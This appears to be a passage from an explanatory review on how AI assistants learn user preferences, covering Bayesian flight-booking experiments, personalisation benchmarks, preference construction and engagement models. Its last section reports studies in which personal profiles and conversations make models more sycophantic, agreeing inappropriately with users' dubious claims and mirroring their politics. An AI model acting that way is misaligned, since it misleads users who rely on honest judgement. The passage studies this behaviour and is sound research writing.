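In the most careful of these experiments, Qiu, Sha and colleagues adapted the flight-booking game of Lin and colleagues so that the assistant had to learn from choices alone (*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, *Nature Communications*, 2026). Each simulated user had one of five settings for each of departure time, duration, number of stops and price, ranging from a strong preference for low values to a strong preference for high ones. Leaving out the user with no preferences gives 5⁴ − 1 = 624 users.

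In each of five rounds, the assistant saw three flights, recommended one, and then learned which one the user had chosen. A single choice can fit several preferences. In one example, a user picks a nonstop flight of about four and a half hours for $750 over a one-stop flight of about seven hours for $370 and a two-stop flight of about ten hours for $100. The user may want a short flight, or may not mind the length and only dislike stops.

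For comparison, the researchers built an exact Bayesian Assistant. It starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each round, it rules out those who would have chosen differently, and it recommends flights according to the average preferences of the rest. After each round, every assistant also had to pick the user's favourite flight in each of 100 new sets of three. Guessing at random would be right a third of the time.

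| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Human participants (48 of the users) | 39% | 47% |

The Bayesian Assistant gained 23 percentage points between the first round and the last, and the best language model gained 13. Gemma 2 9B gained nothing, even when the game was extended to thirty rounds or the model was prompted to reason step by step. People weren't good at the game either, though they improved more than most of the models.

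Part of the problem was that the models didn't use what they had learned. Qiu and colleagues asked them to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, then had a separate program pick flights from the ratings. This raised Gemini's final accuracy from 51% to 57% and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 42% to 50%, so the models had learned more about the user than they used in their own recommendations. The researchers also gave Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences, in words, but its direct recommendations improved by only one point, to 38%. An assistant with this problem would seem slow to learn even if it were told the user's preferences correctly.

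### Who pays for a slow learner

A slow assistant serves users with typical tastes well but takes longer to adapt to unusual ones. Under shrinkage with k = 4, and ignoring noise, if a user's taste is one point from the average, the assistant's guess is within one point of the truth before it receives any signals. It needs four signals to get that close for a user two points from the average, and sixteen for a user five points away. The pull towards the average also shifts the guess about an unusual user in the same direction every time, while noise can shift the guess about a typical user in either direction.

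Qiu and colleagues found that Gemma's final accuracy fell by about ten percentage points for each unit of distance between a user's tastes and the model's starting assumptions, over distances of up to about two units. The Bayesian Assistant, which started with no favourites, showed no such decline.

The researchers also recruited 500 people to play the user. The untrained models did well with them before seeing any choices, but then failed to improve. Most participants wanted cheap flights, so guessing that everyone does was a good strategy. When the researchers kept only the simulated users whose tastes matched those the participants had reported, Gemma's accuracy was around 60% instead of 37%. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, by co-authors van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), describes assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option as a typical shortcut of models without special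 training.

When an assistant adapts too slowly, a traveller who would pay $300 more to avoid a dawn departure has to correct it on every trip. A developer who looks only at average satisfaction could easily miss this harm, because most users want what the assistant would have recommended anyway.

The starting assumption can also be a stereotype. For *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang and colleagues gave fictional users some preferences that fit stereotypes of their backgrounds and others that went against them. To check which was which, they showed a model each preference alone and asked what sort of person would have it. The OpenAI models they tested were less accurate on the preferences that went against stereotypes, even though the conversation history contained evidence of those preferences.

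Taking every signal at face value would still make the assistant's guesses about what users value worse on average. An assistant that learned more from each signal could help unusual users without this loss of accuracy.

### Generic answers with the history in view

Flight choices are artificial evidence, and real assistants usually have conversations to learn from. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Know Me, Respond to Me*, tested fifteen models on PersonaMem, a benchmark with long simulated histories of 20 fictional users whose tastes change. One user loves pizza, then discovers a gluten allergy, and later asks for food recommendations. The model has to pick the most suitable of four replies, and the wrong ones rely on outdated or irrelevant information.

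The best models, from 2024 and early 2025, got about 52% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The relevant facts were in the models' input, but the models were much better at recalling them than at using them to make new recommendations. On average, the fifteen models were right 72% of the time when the reply had to recall why a preference had changed, but only 43% when it had to recommend something that suited the current preference.

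*PersonaMem-v2* made the task harder by revealing most preferences only indirectly. OpenAI's models, including the GPT-5 family, scored between 37% and 48%. Models with strong reasoning did best, so the length of the history wasn't the only difficulty. But training seems able to close much of the gap. After reinforcement learning on such histories, a small four-billion-parameter model reached 53%, and a version that kept only a short running summary of the user reached 55%.

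Language models wrote the histories in both benchmarks, and real people may reveal their tastes differently. In *JARVIS-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead had 42 people log their days for four to six weeks and answer 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. They then tested how well 54 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, could predict the answers. The best model got 55.0% right from the logs alone, compared with 25% for guessing. The best score was 73.2% when models also had a profile of the person and a deliberately vague summary of the survey answers.

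A score of 55% is less bad than it sounds, because a month of logs can't reveal everything and people might not give the same 100 answers twice. The logs were also about half synthetic, because the researchers added invented events to express the survey preferences. Still, the 18-point difference suggests that current models do much better when given a summary of the person's preferences.

Some recent agents infer habits well. *MyPCBench* (2026) tests agents on a computer that holds a fictional user's records. Eleven of its tasks require them to find an unstated rule, such as how much the user usually tips. A Claude Opus model got nine of the eleven exactly right, and GPT-5.5 got five. The test is small, but it shows that a strong model can extract a pattern from many records when a task requires it.

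Changing preferences seem harder to follow. *UserToolBench* (2026) reports a preliminary test with ten users in which models had to act on the latest preference using only the history. GLM-5 did so correctly 49% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro 38% and GPT-5.4 30%. In the benchmark's main tests, a longer history didn't reliably help.

### Is the arithmetic the problem?

All eight language models in the flight experiment date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models are much better at the calculation itself. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to classify a fictional protein from a series of measurements, and gave them the prior and all the likelihoods. Without a reasoning mode, every model they tested was far from the correct posterior. With reasoning on, three newer open models came close, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, identified the proteins as well as an exact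 Bayesian program did.

So if the best current assistants take the time to reason, they probably wouldn't fail at five rounds of flights because they can't do the arithmetic. But nobody gives an assistant the likelihoods for a real person. To learn from the caveats the founder deletes, it has to estimate how often people who like caveats would delete them too, perhaps because a slide had no room. It also has to treat the deletions as evidence, even though she only asked it to fix the formatting.

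### Why good guesses taught more than right answers

Qiu and colleagues also tested a remedy in the flight experiment by training three small models on recorded games. In one set of recordings, the assistant always recommended the flight that the user went on to choose. In the other, the recommendations came from the Bayesian Assistant, which made many mistakes, especially early on. After five rounds, the models trained on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations were more accurate than those trained on the correct ones. Gemma 2 9B reached 76% rather than 61%, Llama 3 8B reached 75% rather than 62%, and Qwen 2.5 7B reached 68% rather than 53%.

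The likely explanation is that the right answer often depends on facts the assistant can't have yet. Two users may make the same choice in the first round and then want different flights from the same three in the second. Training on right answers therefore pairs identical evidence with contradictory recommendations. The Bayesian Assistant makes the same recommendation to both users, so a model trained on its recommendations learns what the evidence supports. In principle, a model trained on enough right answers would learn much the same thing. The training used only 6,240 games, but Qiu and colleagues saw no significant gain from adding more, so noisy answers may not be the whole explanation.

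Two experiments ruled out simpler explanations. If mistakes merely stopped the model from memorising, random mistakes should have helped too, but Gemma reached only 45% when 40% of the recommendations in its training games were random errors. If the effect came from the Bayesian Assistant's accurate prior, a bad prior should have removed it, but Gemma still reached 66% when trained on a Bayesian Assistant that started from the opposite of Gemma's own assumptions.

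The skill carried over to tasks outside the training. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on real products in an online shop. With human users, whose choices matched their stated preferences only about 60% of the time, the trained models beat the Bayesian Assistant. The Bayesian Assistant's likelihoods don't allow for mistakes, so a single careless choice can permanently rule out a user's true preferences. The trained models were less prone to this kind of collapse.

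Tsvilodub and colleagues compared a version of Gemma trained on guesses with one trained on right answers. The first agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, and the second 69%. Simple linear readouts recovered estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both, but more accurately from the first.

To find out whether the models used these estimates, the researchers replaced them with a different set of preferences and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The model trained on guesses got this right 77% of the time, and the model trained on right answers 52%, barely better than chance. The researchers then fed each model's internal estimates into an exact program for choosing flights. Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant rose from 69% to 78% for the model trained on right answers, but only from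 84% to 86% for the model trained on guesses. So the model trained on right answers had useful information about the user that it didn't fully use.

On average, the two versions gave their chosen flight a probability of 0.74 (trained on guesses) and 0.72 (trained on right answers), against 0.46 for the Bayesian Assistant. Accuracy is a better standard for judging their confidence than the 0.46, which comes from a rule that deliberately spreads probability across flights of similar value. Qiu and colleagues measured accuracies of 76% and 61% for Gemma trained in these two ways, so 0.74 looks about right and 0.72 looks overconfident. The version trained on guesses was also better at being unsure when the Bayesian Assistant was unsure. These results come from small models and one tidy task, so they are only suggestive about commercial assistants.

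### Slow with choices, quick with words

A model that learns poorly from behaviour isn't necessarily cautious. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Given flips of a biased coin, the smaller models often kept their predictions too close to even odds, while the larger ones often moved too far towards certainty. The larger models were also better at inferring a film viewer's type from a series of ratings, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions of the viewer's next rating.

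Samanta and colleagues had the same models judge who was at fault in social conflicts that people had described online. The models favoured the person telling the story more when talking with that person than when reading the same evidence as observers. Users who conceded some blame got more reassurance, and users who defended themselves got more sympathy. The final verdict often stayed the same, so the models adapted their manner most.

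A model can therefore learn too little from what a user chooses and still respond strongly to what she says. An instruction like "Be brutally honest" states the preference directly, and developers train assistants to follow instructions. To learn from a choice, however, a model has to compare it with the options the user turned down and consider what kinds of users would have chosen the same way. Even explicit statements don't always help, as Gemma's flight recommendations showed. Perhaps this is because applying stated preferences to flights requires weighing four features against each other, while adopting a harsher tone requires no such calculation.

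An assistant can adapt too quickly to one kind of evidence and too slowly to another, and a single setting for the speed of adaptation can't correct both errors. Suppose a founder wrote "be brutally honest" once, in December, and has since picked the gentler of two drafts a dozen times. An assistant that stored her instruction but learned nothing from her choices will still be blunt with her. If its developer responds to complaints about bluntness by making it slower to react to everything, it will be even slower to learn from her choices.

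## Does what a user signals now show what the user values?

Suppose the founder's assistant had learned properly from both her instruction to be brutally honest and her dozen choices of the gentler draft. She may have been sincere every time, wanting bluntness from an adviser but able to bear only gentle drafts at the end of a working day. Or the instruction may have been bravado, and her choices may reflect her real taste. The assistant couldn't work out which explanation is right from a hundred more signals of the same two kinds.

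### Answers that depend on the question

A 90% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $45 are both worth $9 on average. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments with pairs of bets like these. People first chose the bet they preferred from each pair, and later priced each bet separately. Those who had chosen the likelier win often put a higher price on the bet with the bigger prize. Nobody with a single fixed ranking of the two bets would do both. One explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting for the odds, but have no reason to start there when choosing between bets.

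After two decades of such findings, Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, described a view that had become a main theme of the field: people often construct a preference while answering, instead of reporting one they already had. This claim is easy to overstate. The review article *Values and preferences* points out that it depends on what "constructed" means, since all preferences are constructed if the word only means "sensitive to context". A user with a nut allergy will refuse nuts however the assistant asks, but she has probably never considered how blunt she likes her feedback on a scale from 1 to 10.

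If the assistant shows the founder two drafts, she may choose the kinder one just because it is more pleasant to read. If it asks how honest she wants it to be, she thinks about honesty, and few people say they want less of it. She can therefore give opposite answers to the two questions, and repeating either one won't reveal the conflict. Her dozen choices between drafts share any error introduced by that way of asking, so they count for less than a dozen independent signals, much like several requests made in one evening. Her answer is better evidence if it stays the same when the assistant asks in a different way.

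### Choosing for another day

Hunger, fear and anger also affect what people say they want, including what they say they will want later. People in a calm ("cold") state underestimate how strongly such feelings will move them, and people in a "hot" state underestimate how differently they will feel once it passes. Psychologists call this the hot-cold empathy gap.

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) measured the gap with free snacks. They asked employees at workplaces in Amsterdam to choose a snack for the following week. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, coated nuts and chocolate bars. Some people chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. The snack would arrive at one of those same two times, which made four groups of 50. The table shows how many in each group chose an unhealthy snack.

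| State when choosing | Snack due when hungry | Snack due just after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Just after lunch | 56% | 26% |

People choosing a snack for the following week sensibly considered how hungry they would be then. But their hunger when choosing also affected their choice, even though it would be gone by the time the snack arrived. Among people who would receive the snack just after lunch, 42% of those who were hungry when they chose wanted something unhealthy, compared with 26% of those who weren't.

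Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, explain results like this by *projection bias*: people foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change. In their simplest model, a person's forecast of how much she will enjoy something is a weighted average:

forecast = (1 − α) × enjoyment in the future state + α × enjoyment in the present state

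If α is 0, a person forecasts her future feelings perfectly, and if it is 1, she expects always to feel as she does now. We can estimate α roughly from the snack percentages if we treat them as a stand-in for enjoyment. When people chose and received the snack in the same state, the figure was 78% for hungry people and 26% for people who had just eaten, a gap of 52 points. Hungry people choosing for after lunch shifted their choices by 36 of those points, so α is about 0.3. People who had just eaten and were choosing for a hungry afternoon shifted theirs by 30, so α is about 0.4.

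Projection bias complicates the obvious remedy for a signal of uncertain scope, which is to ask the user. Suppose the assistant asks the founder on the night before her bank meeting, "Should I always be this blunt?" She has to predict what she will want later, and her prediction will be biased towards how she feels that night. She would give a better answer on an ordinary afternoon, when her mood is closer to how she will usually feel when the setting applies.

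Shopping agents face a related problem. Loewenstein and colleagues show that if someone has only one chance to buy a durable good, projection bias is as likely to stop her from buying something she should as to make her buy something she shouldn't. If she has many chances, and returning a purchase is harder than making one, a single day of unusual enthusiasm is enough to make her buy, so people buy too much on average. An agent that orders as soon as its user sounds keen gives her less time to cool off.

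### The same snack a week later

Read and van Leeuwen came back at the promised time and let everyone choose again. Across the four groups, the share taking an unhealthy snack rose from about half to about 83%. Around seven in ten of those who had ordered fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while about one in twenty switched the other way.

Projection bias can't explain all of this. Among people who had just eaten on both occasions, the share making an unhealthy choice rose from 26% in advance to 70% at the time, though they could have predicted their later appetite from their current one. The researchers suggest that people want their future selves to show self-control that they won't exercise today.

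In their numerical example, this happens without any change in what a person thinks of the snacks. Fruit gives her 25 units of benefit at once and 200 later, while chocolate gives 100 at once and 100 later, and she counts any later benefit at half its value. On the day, fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and chocolate 100 + 50 = 150, so she takes the chocolate. A week ahead, all the benefits are still in the future and count half, so fruit is worth 112.5 and chocolate 100, and she orders the fruit.

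The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires helps in judging whether a choice shows what someone values. A first-order desire is a desire to have or do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as the wish not to want the cigarette. Frankfurt cared most about which desire a person wants to act on. In his best-known example, one addict hates his craving and wants not to act on it, while another is content with his, though both may take the same drug equally often.

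*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict very well when she will next smoke and still fail to identify what she values. An assistant judged only by how well it predicts its user's next request could make the same mistake.

Higher-order desires aren't always wiser than the desires they are about. Someone who grew up ashamed of a harmless pleasure may wish she didn't enjoy it. An office worker who orders an apple for next week may mostly like the idea of being someone who eats apples. What a user says on reflection is good evidence of a considered preference, but it can also mislead.

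### How a longer visit can be a worse one

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modeled a media platform that wants to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability p, an item in the feed tempts the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

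The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. Then she would like to leave, but she stays until an item fails to tempt her. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. So:

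expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so she wants five items on average and gains one unit from each. The platform then makes its content steadily more tempting without making it any better.

| Chance that an item tempts her (p) | Items per visit | Her welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
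| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement nearly doubles while her welfare falls by four fifths. In the last row, a visit would leave her worse off, so she stops coming. To the platform, a series of successful changes seems to have ended with a devoted user quitting for no reason.

If the platform had instead made its content interesting for longer, raising q to 0.89 with no temptation, she would again stay for nine items, but her welfare would be 9 instead of 1. The platform can't tell these two cases apart from session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in this model, the most engaging content can be worse for the user than some alternative in only two ways. It may be more tempting, or it may hold her interest longer while giving her less per item, like a string of instructional videos where one short video would do. An assistant that spread a simple answer over five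 messages would also be holding her interest longer while giving her less per message.

Temptation isn't always harmful. In another example, more tempting content is also more enjoyable, and engagement and welfare rise together up to a point. The model also assumes rather than shows that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones, though this is reasonable for someone scrolling at 2 a.m.

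### The donut shop and the vegetarian cafe

An assistant could try to infer a user's weaknesses along with her values. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that does this for simulated people looking for somewhere to eat. The people differ in how much they like each place, what they believe about it, how strongly they prefer sooner rewards, whether they foresee their own temptations, and how random their choices are. The program calculates how likely each combination of these traits is to produce the observed route, then applies Bayes' rule to all the combinations at once.

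Its simulated people divide the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where a higher k means more impatience. An extra step of delay therefore matters more when the reward is near. Someone like this may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

Suppose such a person prefers the vegetarian cafe to the donut shop. If she doesn't foresee temptation, she takes the shortest route to the cafe, which passes the donut shop, and stops there for donuts instead. If she does foresee it, she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Evans and colleagues gave the program three outings, two that ended with donuts and one in which she took the longer route and ate at the cafe. The program gave a 59% probability that she prefers the cafe, whereas counting visits would suggest that she prefers donuts.

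One outing can outweigh two others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donut lover goes to the donut shop 90% of the time and takes the long route to the cafe only 3% of the time, because she has no reason to avoid donuts. A cafe lover who is easily tempted goes to the donut shop 60% of the time and takes the long route 20% of the time. The probability of two donut trips and one detour is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.024 for the donut lover and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.072 for the cafe lover. If both were equally likely at the start, the cafe lover is now about three times as likely. The detour outweighs the donut trips because a donut lover would rarely take it.

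When Evans and colleagues showed the same outings to 50 people, 54% thought she preferred the cafe. That is too close to half to show that most people would think so, but it suggests that people don't simply count visits. Agreement with human judges is also a limited test, since the judges could share the program's mistakes. In another experiment, people knew nothing about the person except a single route. Many explained it without temptation, saying that the person might not have known a nearer donut shop was open or might have liked the farther one better.

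### Different values, same behaviour

Evans and colleagues got a usable answer partly because their program considered only a few kinds of weakness. If we allow any kind, behaviour alone can't show what a person values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a set of values and a *planner*, which is whatever turns those values into actions. They prove that for any behaviour and any set of values, some planner would produce that behaviour from those values.

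At least three odd explanations fit everything the founder will ever do. She might value exactly what she does and pursue it perfectly. She might value the opposite and always choose what is worst by her own standards. Or she might value nothing and act out of pure habit. This is the *identifiability problem*, in which the same choices fit different pairs of values and biases. Further observation can't separate these explanations because they all predict her behaviour perfectly, whereas hypotheses with wrong likelihoods predict it badly.

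Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the odd pairs, because these are hardly more complicated than a plain description of the behaviour, while a sensible account of human biases is long. They also argue that reversing both the values and the planner in the sensible account gives a pair of about the same complexity. Part of the argument is informal, because nobody has settled which measures of simplicity are reasonable.

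They conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" that it can't get from observation alone, such as that regret usually indicates a mistake. People constantly judge each other to be acting against their own interests, and they often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions. Still, an assistant's view of what the founder really values will always rest partly on assumptions that her behaviour can't confirm.

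### Users who are still finding out

Some users don't yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several film genres before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. An assistant that inferred her tastes from her early choices would mistake experiments for preferences.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the user learns well enough for her average loss from poor choices to shrink towards zero. An observer can then pick the best option almost as well as she does by copying her last choice, but it can't in general learn how much she likes anything else. Suppose she always picks thrillers. She may like only thrillers, or she may like every genre equally and have no reason to switch. The observer can't tell which from her choices, so it wouldn't know whether she'd enjoy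 another genre when no thriller is available.

The observer can learn more from a user who sometimes picks her second or third favourite, and does so more often the closer it is to her first. If she settles into choosing thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, those frequencies show how much more she likes one genre than another, provided the observer knows how strongly her choices follow her tastes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for such users, inferring preferences from average frequencies becomes accurate over time, as each user's own estimates of the options improve. An assistant that recommended only thrillers after she had picked a few would lose this information.

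### When a bias looks like a taste

A bias can be permanent, unlike a learner's early mistakes, which fade with experience. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated users who keep trying options and favour those that seem to work, but misread some of the results. Suppose blunt feedback improves the founder's work 80% of the time and gentle feedback 40%, and she mistakes half of the failures for successes. Blunt feedback then seems to her to work 90% of the time and gentle feedback 70%. She will behave exactly like an unbiased user for whom those are the true rates, so an observer who sees only her choices can't tell the two apart. In simulations, the researchers' classifiers were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

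The bias does limited harm here because blunt feedback still does better. Confirmation bias is worse because the more a user trusts an option, the more likely she is to explain away its failures. In one simulation, users with confirmation bias lost 17 times as much as unbiased users over 1,000 rounds, often because they had settled on a worse option.

Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect this kind of bias by making the favourite option fail repeatedly. Biased users keep choosing it after unbiased users have given up. In simulations, reliably separating the two groups took 16 to 27 rounds. The researchers call this method far too disruptive for real use and say that nobody should fabricate outcomes. An assistant shouldn't give the founder bad advice to see whether she notices. With her agreement, it could review one chapter of her plan bluntly and the next gently, then ask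 a week later which review led her to change something.

### Who decides what she really wants?

Once a company accepts that choices can misrepresent values, it can explain away any choice it dislikes. The founder turns off notifications, and the company keeps sending notifications because it has decided that her considered preference is to finish her business plan. Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes this worry more serious, because some account of her biases will always fit the company's conclusion.

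Taking every signal at face value doesn't avoid the problem, because it also assumes something about how choices relate to values. An assistant that did this would keep serving tempting videos to the user who wanted five and watched nine. A better safeguard is to treat any claim about a user's considered preference as a prediction of what she will later say and do, which can turn out to be false. Three tests would limit the designer's power.

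One sign that a preference reflects a user's values is that it stays stable over time. If the founder wants bluntness on calm days as well as before deadlines, and however the assistant asks, the preference is probably more than a mood. Stability alone isn't enough, because a smoker who wants to quit may still smoke every day. Stability is also weaker evidence if the assistant has been shaping the preference.

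Later regret would identify the smoker's problem. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they wanted to spend and comparing their answers with the time they spent. In the worked example, a user watches nine items but wanted only five, and the excess of four implies p = 0.8 in the model. Behaviour can support such surveys, since many people may leave straight after a suggested break or sign up for reminders to take one. But a platform shouldn't just minimise regret, because people who avoid a service have no time on it to regret. Regret can also reflect bad luck, as when the founder resents a fair review because the bank turned her down.

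The last test is the user's goals, stated in her own words and kept where she can edit them. They show what she wants to achieve, but they can be wishful, as the people in Amsterdam who abandoned their apples suggest. If a user plans to eat fruit every week, takes chocolate every week and never minds, her plan may be a less reliable guide to what she values than her choices.

A designer should therefore have an assistant question a user's current request only if both the user's later regret and her stated goals support doing so. Even then, the assistant should only remind her or ask. For example, if she has told it not to keep her working past midnight, it can mention this at midnight, but it should carry on if she says to.

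Because the founder's signals conflict, the assistant could ask about the reviews she has already had. If she says the blunt ones were unpleasant but made her fix the cash-flow forecast, and that she wants to find the plan's problems before the bank does, then she values bluntness about the plan, even though she picks the gentler drafts in the evening. If she says she stopped reading the blunt reviews halfway through, her choice of drafts was the better guide to what she values.

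## Does knowing more about a user make models more sycophantic?

An assistant should remember the founder's answer about her reviews. If it knows that blunt reviews made her fix the cash-flow forecast, it can be blunt about the plan and gentler about everything else. But in most of the experiments that tested the effect of giving a model information about a user, the model became more likely to agree with the user when it shouldn't have. The effect ranges from nothing to 45 percentage points, depending on the model, the form the information takes and what the user wants from the conversation.

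### Which agreement counts?

If the founder correctly says that rent is her largest cost, the assistant should agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), therefore counts only *inappropriate agreement* as sycophancy and treats needless criticism of a sound claim as a separate error.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes an earlier test, SycEval, that separates two kinds of yielding to pressure from a user. In "progressive" sycophancy, yielding leads the model to the right answer, and in "regressive" sycophancy, the model gives up a right answer. Even the progressive kind isn't reassuring, because a model that yields to anyone who objects corrects itself only when the user happens to be right.

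*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of excessive mirroring. *Agreement sycophancy* mirrors the user's good opinion of herself, as when an assistant tells a founder she was right to shout at her business partner. *Perspective sycophancy* mirrors her viewpoint, as when an assistant explains the minimum wage only from an employer's side because she is an employer, even if it never says she is right. It is harder to decide when this second kind of mirroring is excessive, because a good explanation often starts from what matters to the reader.

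It also helps to separate manner from substance, as *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) does. Its measure of affective alignment covers warmth, sympathy and hedging, while its measure of epistemic alignment covers whether the model adopts the user's beliefs and abandons its own position. An assistant can console the founder about a refused loan and still tell her that the bank had a reasonable objection.

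### Two weeks of ordinary use

Jain and colleagues are the only researchers in this group who used real people's conversations. They had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, asking it whatever they normally would. Each student made an average of 90 queries, all in one continuous conversation.

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten quarrels, with and without this material. The quarrels came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and in all ten cases its members had decided that the poster was. Another model, GPT-4o, marked an answer as sycophantic only if the answer didn't even suggest that the user had done something wrong.

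A model received either the full conversation or a user profile distilled from it. The profile came with a prompt asking the model to personalise its answer.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the user's conversation | Change with the user's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
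| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

A profile therefore raised Gemini's rate from 30% to roughly 75%. Personal circumstances can excuse bad behaviour, but facts about 38 students seem unlikely to have excused so much of it.

A profile holds less information than the conversation it summarises, yet in three of the models it had a far larger effect on sycophancy, so the amount of information about the user can't explain the difference. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise may have mattered more than the personal details, but their design can't separate the two. They also had the students rate how accurately Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini described their personalities. The models were not significantly more sycophantic towards students who rated the descriptions as more accurate.

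As a control, the researchers gave the models equally long conversations assembled from UltraChat, a collection of artificial chats about facts and writing tasks. These contained nothing about the user, but agreement still rose by 15 points in Llama, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. For Gemini and GPT 4.1 Mini, that is about as much as the user's own conversation added, so much of the apparent response to the user may be an effect of any long chat. The Llama figures are less reliable because it gave gibberish answers after many of the long conversations, and the researchers excluded those cases.

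The students judged perspective sycophancy themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on a topic such as immigration or taxes, once with access to the student's conversation and once without. The students then rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation matched their own politics. On average, access to the conversation made no significant difference to the ratings.

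Explanations were closer to the student's views when the model could work out the student's politics. Compared with cases where the model declined to guess, explanations were about 0.4 points closer for Claude and 0.24 points closer for GPT 4.1 Mini when the student called the guess "very accurate". These shifts are small, but we would expect them if the models were tailoring their explanations to an inferred viewpoint. Many students had given the models little evidence of their politics. Claude's guess was at least somewhat accurate for 45% of students, and GPT 4.1 Mini's for 71%.

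### Someone else's profile

Giving a model information about a different user is a better test of whether it is responding to this user in particular. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with the fictional users from Jiang and colleagues' *PersonaMem-v2*.

They had Claude write SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages in the voices of these users. Each message made a dubious claim and pressed for agreement, for example through flattery, emotional pressure or an appeal to authority. Fourteen models answered the messages with different material placed before them, and a grading model judged the answers using notes on how sound each claim was. With no personal material, the models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time on average.

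| Material before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 points |
| A different user's profile | +0.35 points (not significant) |
| The user's own earlier conversation | +1.7 points |
| A different user's conversation | +2.2 points |
| Equally long text about maths, science and coding | −1.45 points |
| The user's own profile, then the maths, science and coding text | +2.42 points |

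It hardly mattered whose conversations the models were given. A stranger's conversation raised inappropriate agreement slightly more than the user's own, and a mixture with only about a tenth personal text raised it by 2.4 points. The models seem to have reacted to personal chat itself. The technical text slightly reduced agreement, so length wasn't the cause. That conflicts with the UltraChat result, perhaps because UltraChat is more conversational, or because the two teams tested different models on different kinds of question.

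The effect of a profile depended heavily on whose it was. The user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Inference about the user could explain this, but so could the way the messages were written. Claude built each message around something in the persona that would make disagreement awkward, such as credentials in an unrelated field or a record of good deeds, so the user's own profile supports the message, while the other profile, chosen to be as different as possible, may contradict it.

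Suppose the founder writes that, as a former accountant, she knows her forecast is sound. Her claim carries more weight if her profile confirms that career, and less if it describes her as a swimming teacher. Either profile is evidence about her credibility, not about what she values. *PersistBench* (2026) lists deference to claimed expertise as one of three ways in which stored memories lead to sycophancy, alongside reinforcing the user's beliefs and flattering the user's identity. Giving an accountant some credit is reasonable, but not when the forecast is unsound.

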